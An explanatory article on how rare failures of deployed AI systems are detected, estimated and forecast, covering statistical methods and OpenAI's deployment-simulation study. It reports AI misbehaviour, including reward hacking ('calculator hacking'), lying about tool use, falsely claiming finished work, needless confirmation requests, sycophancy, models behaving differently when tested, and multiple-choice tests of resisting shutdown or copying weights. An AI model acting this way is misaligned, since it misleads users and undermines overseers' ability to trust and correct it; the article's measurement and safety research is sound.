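# How rare failures of deployed AI systems are found, reviewed and turned into tests

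## What counts as a rare failure in a deployed AI system

A tail event in a deployed AI system is a failure that is rare in any single use but either serious or frequent enough across all users to matter. The name comes from statistics, where the tail of a distribution holds the uncommon outcomes. A system counts as deployed once real users work with it. Most of the public evidence concerns products that run on large language models, namely chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. An incident is an event in which a running system caused harm or behaved in a way that needed a response.

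An AI product can pass every test its developers run before release and still fail badly once in a hundred thousand or ten million uses. This happens partly because people use a whole stack of software, of which the model is only one layer, and partly because no test comes close to the volume of real use.

### The layers between a user and an answer

The innermost layer is the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Given a text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a common filter that keeps out most nonsense by considering only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of typically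 0.99 or 0.999. The software still picks randomly among the remaining tokens, so the same question can get different answers.

The serving software sends each request to a machine and runs the model's computation there. A large model does not fit on one chip, so Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more. It runs them on three families of hardware (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), each of which needs its own optimisations. A mistake in any of these optimisations can make the model's answers worse even when its weights are unchanged.

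The next layer is the harness, the software that supplies the model with its system prompt, tools, memory and settings. The system prompt contains standing instructions that come before anything the user types, and a setting might control how long the model reasons before it replies. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness can also fail by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a run of complaints to three product changes, none of them to the serving layer.

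Tools are the outermost layer. They let a model search the web, run code or change records in a company's database, which connects it to systems the developer does not control. A flight-booking agent may say that a flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how engineers at the digital bank Nubank ran simulated customer conversations through their service agents before release. They found failed tool calls and a serving configuration that lacked a tool-call parser, the component that turns a model's text into an instruction a tool can execute. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the missing parser.

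### The usual checks before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company ran on new ChatGPT models at the time, and other developers use much the same set. The first are offline evaluations, in which a program or another model scores each output on a fixed set of prompts or tasks, outside real use. OpenAI's evaluations covered math, coding, chat performance and personality, and the company used the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Experts also spent time talking with each candidate model, looking for anything that felt wrong but that the scores might have missed.

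Safety evaluations check whether a model meets a minimum standard. In spring 2025, the evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while the company measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also tested whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and put them through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a few users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's.

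Many companies also use a canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. If a faulty version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%, and engineers can return the system to its previous version (a rollback) before most users notice. Google argues that test environments are never identical to real operation, so some defects appear only when real requests arrive.

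All of these checks are useful, but the offline ones give little idea of how often a failure will happen in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, gives three reasons. The test prompts cover too few of the things people do with a model. Testers pick prompts that are hard or adversarial, so the failure rate on them doesn't directly measure the rate in production traffic, the real requests that users send. And models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. The study includes a check on OpenAI's own collection of difficult prompts, which covers various kinds of disallowed content. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, the collection predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

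### Four kinds of tail event

Failures that slip past these checks come about in different ways, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

- A rare input: a user sends something that almost nobody sends and no test contained, such as a question about a child's medicine written half in English and half in Tagalog.
- A rare sample from an ordinary input: thousands of people ask for a summary of a standard contract, and in one case the random draw of tokens leads to a summary that leaves out the penalty clause.
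- A rare system condition: the request is ordinary but the software around the model is in an unusual state, as when a bug in Claude Code discarded the model's earlier reasoning, though only in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour.
- A mild shift in behaviour that does serious harm to a few users: an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model more eager to please everyone, which was merely uncomfortable for many people but a possible danger to someone in a mental health crisis.

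A method that finds one kind of rare failure can be useless for another. Finding rare inputs requires a wider range of prompts, and running the old prompts again will not help. Finding rare samples instead requires running the same prompt many times. This is the only direct way to measure the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed prompt produces a given behaviour when the model's answer is sampled. Developers do repeat their tests, though usually to measure common failures. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time and will therefore succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). A few repetitions are enough to expose unreliability of that size, but far too few to reliably find a behaviour with an elicitation probability of one in 100,000.

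Trying new prompts or repeating old ones will not reveal a failure caused by a rare system condition unless the test also reproduces that condition, such as an idle hour or a particular type of chip. A mild shift in the system's behaviour appears in many answers but hurts few people. Each answer may look acceptable by itself, so the shift shows up only when someone compares many answers from the old and new versions or looks specifically at conversations with vulnerable people.

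The kind of failure is not always obvious in real cases. During one of the faults that Anthropic investigated in 2025, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The cause was a compiler bug that surfaced only under certain configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). An engineer who blamed the bad answers on chance in sampling would have had no reason to look for the bug.

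### The arithmetic of scale

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests. A failure that happens once in 10 million requests will happen about 100 times a day in a product that handles a billion requests a day:

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100

The table applies a few failure rates to two daily volumes and to an offline evaluation of 10,000 prompts. It makes the generous assumption that the test prompts resemble real use.

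| Failure rate | Expected in a test of 10,000 prompts | Expected per day at 1 billion requests | Expected per day at 2.5 billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 100 | 250 |

At one in 10 million, a developer would have to run the whole test about a thousand times to expect a single failure.

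The last column shows a real volume. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and more than 700 million people used it each week. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion active users during 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). If each user still sent as many messages as in 2025, the total would be roughly 4.3 billion a day, and the one-in-10-million failure would occur about 430 times a day. This projection is rough because the two user counts may not measure the same thing. Use per person may also have grown. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

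Measured rates of misbehaviour are often well above one in 10 million. Williams and colleagues found what they call calculator hacking in about 35 of every 100,000 responses they sampled from GPT-5.4's real traffic. It is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. They also set in advance the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour, about 3 in 100,000. The study was not designed to find behaviours below that rate, though one just below it could occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion responses.

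A failure rate also means little unless it is clear whether it is measured per model call, per task or per user. Suppose a coding agent calls its model 200 times to finish a task, and each call has a one in 100,000 chance of a serious error. If the errors are independent, about one task in 500 will contain one. If each message carries the same risk, a person who sends ten messages a day has a 3% to 4% chance of encountering a serious error within a year. In practice, errors are often not independent. When Anthropic misrouted some requests in 2025, a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the damage was concentrated on some users, which the average rate did not show.

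The count also doesn't measure harm. A hundred dangerous answers about medication a day would be an emergency, while the same number of misplaced commas would not be a tail event.

### Why ordinary alarms miss these failures

Companies that run large online services have monitored them with automatic alarms for decades. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends four basic measurements: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the machines are to their limits. These work well for detecting a broken web server, which is slow or returns an error code. But when a language model invents a court case, it returns a complete, well-formed reply at normal speed, so the server records a success.

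Long before chatbots, Google's engineers counted a successful response with the wrong content as an error, and noted that only an end-to-end test would catch it. Such a test is simple for a price lookup, because the response can be compared with the right price. An open-ended question has no single right answer, so a person or another model has to read the reply and judge it.

Rare failures can also be too infrequent to set off an alarm. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024, and reproduces an alarm that goes off when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. A failure rate of one in 100,000 is 4,000 times lower, so it would not set off that alarm even if the server could recognise every bad answer.

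In the same study, engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Not all of that difference comes from the nature of AI, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. But wrong or poor content, which the researchers call invalid inference, made up 14.5% of the severe incidents they analysed in depth, and users were often the ones who noticed it.

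More sensitive alarms would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms. These were already more common in the AI services than in the others, at 11.0% against 3.8%, and Google warns that engineers who receive too many alerts begin to ignore them. It advises against ever triggering an alert merely because "something seems a bit weird". That is sensible for most software, but a few odd complaints may be the only early evidence of a rare failure. Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the first reports of its 2025 faults from the normal variation in user feedback.

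Once engineers have contained an incident, they write an incident review, or postmortem, which records what happened, why it happened, why nobody caught it sooner and what will change. The practice became standard in running large software services, and *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's version. The rule that a review should not blame individuals is older. Google's *Postmortem Culture* traces it to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill and people who fear punishment may keep quiet about them.

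## Estimating the rate of a failure nobody has seen yet

A test that finds no failures shows that the failure rate is probably below some limit, not that it is zero. The limit depends on the size of the test, and the rule of three is a quick way to calculate it. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The rule gives the highest failure rate at which a clean result would not be surprising. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who runs 1,000 tests without a failure can claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 0.3%. In a product that handles 10 million requests a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. Claiming a rate below one in 10 million would take 30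 million clean tests.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first appearance in the medical literature to 1975. AI researchers also use it to decide how many tests to run. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which presents a reliability benchmark for AI agents, calculates that claiming the chance of damage is under 1% requires a few hundred harmless runs per condition.

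The limit may be far above the true rate. A small test gives a high limit even if the system is very good. In drug safety, the rule can make a side effect that nobody observed look more common than it is.

### When a clean result means less than it seems

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that someone notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. The same question applies to a grader, the model or program that judges whether an output shows a given failure. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

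Repeated attempts also complicate the estimate, because 100 answers to each of ten prompts do not count as 1,000 independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers have published. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is even less informative, and it may have been rounded. The paper covers only one selected document per developer, so it does not establish how common such reporting is.

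More elaborate statistical methods still need assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops upper limits on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task, but warns that these limits hold only under modelling assumptions that audits do not test.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats every passed test alike, even though one prompt that passed might fail once in 50 tries and another once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that a test did not show. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the prompt produces the failure on a given try. The highest values of p tend to grow predictably as the number of prompts increases, so a small test can be used to forecast failures in a much larger deployment.

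The method has five steps:

1. Draw test prompts from the same source as the prompts in real use, and estimate p for each one.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score: 0.001 becomes −1.93, 0.01 becomes −1.53 and 0.5 becomes 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability of each, which is the share of all prompts that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 prompts, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth highest.
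4. Fit a straight line through the ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the survival probability on the other.
5. Extend the line to rarer prompts than the test contained, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives the reason for expecting a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding a high score x is roughly e^(−(x − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of this is −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with the regular improvement of models during training and check the forecasts against data, but they do not prove that language models' scores behave this way.

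To make a forecast, let Q be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Its survival probability is 1/n, so the line gives:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, so Q rises with n. The paper prints the last line as −(log n − b)/a, with the wrong sign for b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign. The forecast probability is then p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

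### A worked example

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, p is 0.001 for the prompt at the 1-in-100 level and 0.01 for the one at the 1-in-1,000 level. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 3 to 2, a drop of one third, as prompts become ten times rarer. If the score follows a straight line, −log p shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten in rarity.

| Rarity of the prompt | −log₁₀ p | p | Source |
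|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.00 | 0.001 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.01 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.33 | 0.046 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.89 | 0.13 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.59 | 0.26 | forecast |

The worst of 100,000 prompts would fail about one time in eight. Yet if the other prompts follow the same line, sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would reveal a failure only about one time in 20.

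The sign of b matters in this example. In natural logarithms, a is about −5.68 and b is about −15.58. With the sign as printed, the formula gives p = 0.97 for the 1-in-100 prompt, but the measured value was 0.001.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities, including worst-query risk and behaviour frequency. Worst-query risk is the highest p among n prompts, which is 0.13 in the example when n is 100,000. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen threshold, which is about one in 47 million in the example when the threshold is 0.5.

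Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even if no single prompt is especially likely to cause one. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

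Jones and colleagues first tried the method on misuse, using prompts designed to get hazardous chemical or biological information from Anthropic's Claude models. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 topics. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For comparison, they used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

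The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a separate experiment on misaligned choices.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
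| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but most forecasts were closer than that. For misuse, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The average error fell by about 0.7 as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The straight-line fit underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

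Most of the misuse forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence. The researchers could compute this directly from the model's token probabilities, but it excludes answers that give the same information in other words. They therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checking each for a telltale keyword. In deployments of up to 10,000 prompts, the average error for worst-query risk was 0.17. In cases where no test prompt succeeded more than half the time but a later prompt did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

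In the experiment on misaligned choices, which involved no attackers, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. One of the two answers to each question was a misaligned action, such as gaining power, resisting a shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit.

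The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The two methods' average errors in those cases were 0.14 and 0.18. The methods did about equally well at forecasting scores that combined ten questions. The researchers also caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

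### Where the forecasts can fail

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but real use changes over time, and attackers adapt to whatever a model refuses. Even if the distribution stays the same, a small test can miss an entire kind of prompt.

Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model has to keep a password secret. Most prompts are moderately difficult attempts to extract it, but 0.32% are attacks that an algorithm optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The forecast is then too low, because the line describes only the ordinary attempts. A better curve would not help if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

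The problem also occurs with prompts written by real people. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. But most forecasts in the misuse experiments of Jones and colleagues were not too low, possibly because one language model wrote all the prompts for each misuse topic from the same instructions. Those prompts are probably more alike than prompts from thousands of different users.

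Fitting the line to only ten points makes it sensitive to chance. In the worked example, if the prompt at the 1-in-1,000 level had p = 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would drop from 0.13 to 0.04. If that prompt had p = 0.02, the forecast would rise to 0.29. A fit to ten points is steadier than a fit to two, but Schwarzer and Niekum show that some of this noise remains even when the true tail is perfectly straight. The usual way of estimating survival probabilities also pushes ten-point forecasts slightly upwards on average.

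The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line becomes straight. If the highest probabilities grow faster beyond the tested range than the line predicts, the forecast is too low, and no one could tell from the test data. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, such as from 100 prompts to 90,000. A forecast from 1,000 test prompts to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day would span more than six orders of magnitude.

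They expect the method to work at such volumes because this extends the same line only a little further. The results on toxic messages give reason to doubt this. In one case, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose as an example of a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was already too low by a factor of about 60.

Their own solution is to fine-tune the model so that its highest scores lie closer to the line, which makes the same simple forecast more accurate. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password example. A version designed to alter the model as little as possible cut it about threefold on the toxic messages. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Such a model therefore needs checking with measurements not used in its training.

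### Measuring very small probabilities

All of these forecasts depend on knowing p for the test prompts, and measuring it by sampling answers one by one is slow. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probability of around one in 100,000 may take about a million answers to measure reliably. Nearly all of those answers would be harmless and add little information.

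Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed to estimate the failure rate. The researcher draws answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. To correct for the change, the researcher weights each failing answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

Suppose the original fails once in 100,000 answers and the copy once in ten, and every failing answer is 10,000 times as likely under the copy. Then 1,000 answers from the copy contain about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000. This is the true rate, found with a hundredth or less of the answers needed when sampling from the original. In practice the weights vary. If the copy hardly ever produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, a moderate sample will probably miss it and the estimate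 will be too low.

An early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), varied the prompts instead of the answers. Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate how often a randomly generated prompt would make a small model output a particular token. They first established the true probabilities by running the model on more than four billion random prompts, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method they tested could run the model only about 65,000 times.

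Importance sampling, which steered the search towards prompts likely to produce the token, gave the best estimates. A second approach, which fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extended it into the tail, did worse but was still better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because it does not require finding a prompt that causes the failure, which may be extremely hard to do. Their models had at most four layers, and their prompts were strings of independently chosen tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate either approach would be on a commercial chatbot.

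Later work moved to whole answers from larger models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed that checking a single answer per request can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

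For importance sampling, the researchers made an altered copy of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The researchers could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

They also found that ordinary paraphrases of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Paraphrasing one request to Phi-4 raised the estimate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The higher figure is large enough for their comparison of 10,000 plain samples to confirm, but the lower one is far too small. A developer who measures p for one wording therefore learns little about p for other wordings that users might choose.

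Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of their paraphrases to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%, with good results. This was an easier test than real deployment, because the random split put paraphrases of the same requests in both groups. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a September 2026 paper, also uses altered models, but alters them over several rounds.

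Other recent methods do not change the model. Liu and colleagues generate many answers in parallel and pause at set points to compare them. They copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the rest. If they turn an answer with a weight of 1/1,000 into ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/10,000, so the total weight stays the same. The estimate is correct on average however they choose the answers to copy, but a poor choice makes it noisier. They choose using the model's internal activations, so this method also requires access to the model's internals.

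*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from statistical physics that needs only the model's answers. The technique repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer and tends to keep changes that make it more unusual. The researchers applied it to a tiny model trained on children's stories, looking for text that was very hard to read. They could measure probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could with about the same number of generated tokens. Their error analysis suggests that the estimates for the rarest text have roughly the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially with longer runs.

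Another option is multilevel splitting, which breaks a tiny probability into larger ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this method. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred. Each stage is common enough to measure with a modest sample, and multiplying the six results gives the estimate. The method requires a score for how close an output is to failure, because a pass-or-fail result has no intermediate stages.

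Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied a similar idea to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through ordinary access. They estimated how often prompts would trigger excessively long answers, sometimes from only 200 evaluations. But their prompts were strings of tokens selected by a mathematical procedure, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not show how often real users would meet the problem. Deployment simulation, which replays the openings of real conversations through a new model, uses far more realistic prompts, but its estimates become imprecise when failures are very rare.

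## Replaying past conversations through a new model

People's conversations with a popular chatbot's earlier models give its developer a huge supply of realistic test prompts. Deployment simulation uses them to predict how an unreleased model will behave. The developer removes the old model's latest reply from a real conversation and has the new model write that reply instead. OpenAI built the method while developing its GPT-5 series, and Williams and colleagues tested how well the predictions matched the models' behavior after release.

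The method has five steps:

1. Sample conversation openings. The developer picks user messages at random from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Regenerate the next reply. The new model answers each opening in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. Audit for new failures. An automated system searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
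4. Freeze the graders and estimate the rates. The developer adds any new kinds of misbehaviour to its list and fixes the instructions for each grader. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast for real use.
5. Check the forecasts after release. The same graders run on the new model's real traffic, and the developer reports how far off the forecasts were.

For example, if a grader flags 20 of 200,000 replayed replies as harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. If the rate in real traffic turns out to be 15 per 100,000, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The replay rate can be used directly as the forecast because the openings are a random sample of real use.

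Each replay covers a single reply. In real use, people would react to the new model's answer, and the conversation could go differently. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### How the researchers tested the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before replying. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and an automatic process first removed identifying information. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the measured rates may not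 hold for those uses.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned misaligned conduct, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation, both in the replays and in real traffic. A forecast can therefore match the measured rate even if the grader makes the same mistakes in both settings.

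Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing collection of difficult prompts, which covers only harmful content. The other assumed that each failure would be as common as with the previous model.

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered their main forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the data for the simpler forecasts, and both corrections made the replay look less impressive.

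### Predicting the direction and the rate

In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of a category of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the scores could not indicate a direction. With misaligned conduct included, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

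The advantage disappeared for smaller changes. In the other 14 cases of harmful content, the replay was right eight times and the difficult prompts were right nine times. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% without saying that it applied only to larger changes. The omission matters because developers do not know before release which rates will change that much.

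Williams and colleagues also compared 60 forecast rates with the rates they later measured and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, so the correlation mainly shows that the replay can distinguish common failures from rare ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error is a factor of 1.5 and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

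The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
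| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was nearly exact. For the last three behaviours, the developer's forecasts were less accurate than assuming no change.

The replay was no better overall than assuming the old rates would hold. It gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score depended on the probability each forecast gave to the observed number of failures, so a few bad misses could outweigh many small successes. The replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Its built-in errors matter most when a rate changes little, because the old rate is then already almost right.

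The replay did better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, with p = 0.047 for the average score. Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, were not statistically significantly better than either alternative (p = 0.64 against the old rates and 0.13 against the difficult prompts).

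### Calculator hacking

The best evidence that a replay can reveal an unexpected failure comes from GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. Someone who asked the model to add up a list of expenses, for instance, might have received the correct total but been misled into thinking it had looked something up. The study measured a higher rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 than of any other misaligned behaviour in any of the models.

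Williams and colleagues later tested whether a replay would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They had GPT-5.1 continue conversations from GPT-5's traffic and ran the automated audit on the replies. The audit would have surfaced the behaviour. The old conversations were enough to bring it out, even though it was new in GPT-5.1.

This is only one case, involving a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they ran the test. They describe it as limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is. For GPT-5.4, their audit of real traffic found no new kind of misalignment. They concluded that none occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies, since a behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

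Detecting calculator hacking was easier than predicting its rate. The replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A team that relied on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall sharply from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

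### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people send different messages once the new model is out. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers could separate these two sources of error by also replaying the model's own traffic through it.

| Comparison | Source of any difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against its real replies | The replay environment |
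| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | Changed traffic |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against its real replies | Both together |

Errors from an unfaithful environment and from a change in traffic multiply, so they can cancel out. If the first halves the measured rate and the second doubles it, the forecast looks accurate despite both errors.

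The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly faithful, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking (21 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 8). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated the replayed answers differently from the live product, and they have since fixed this.

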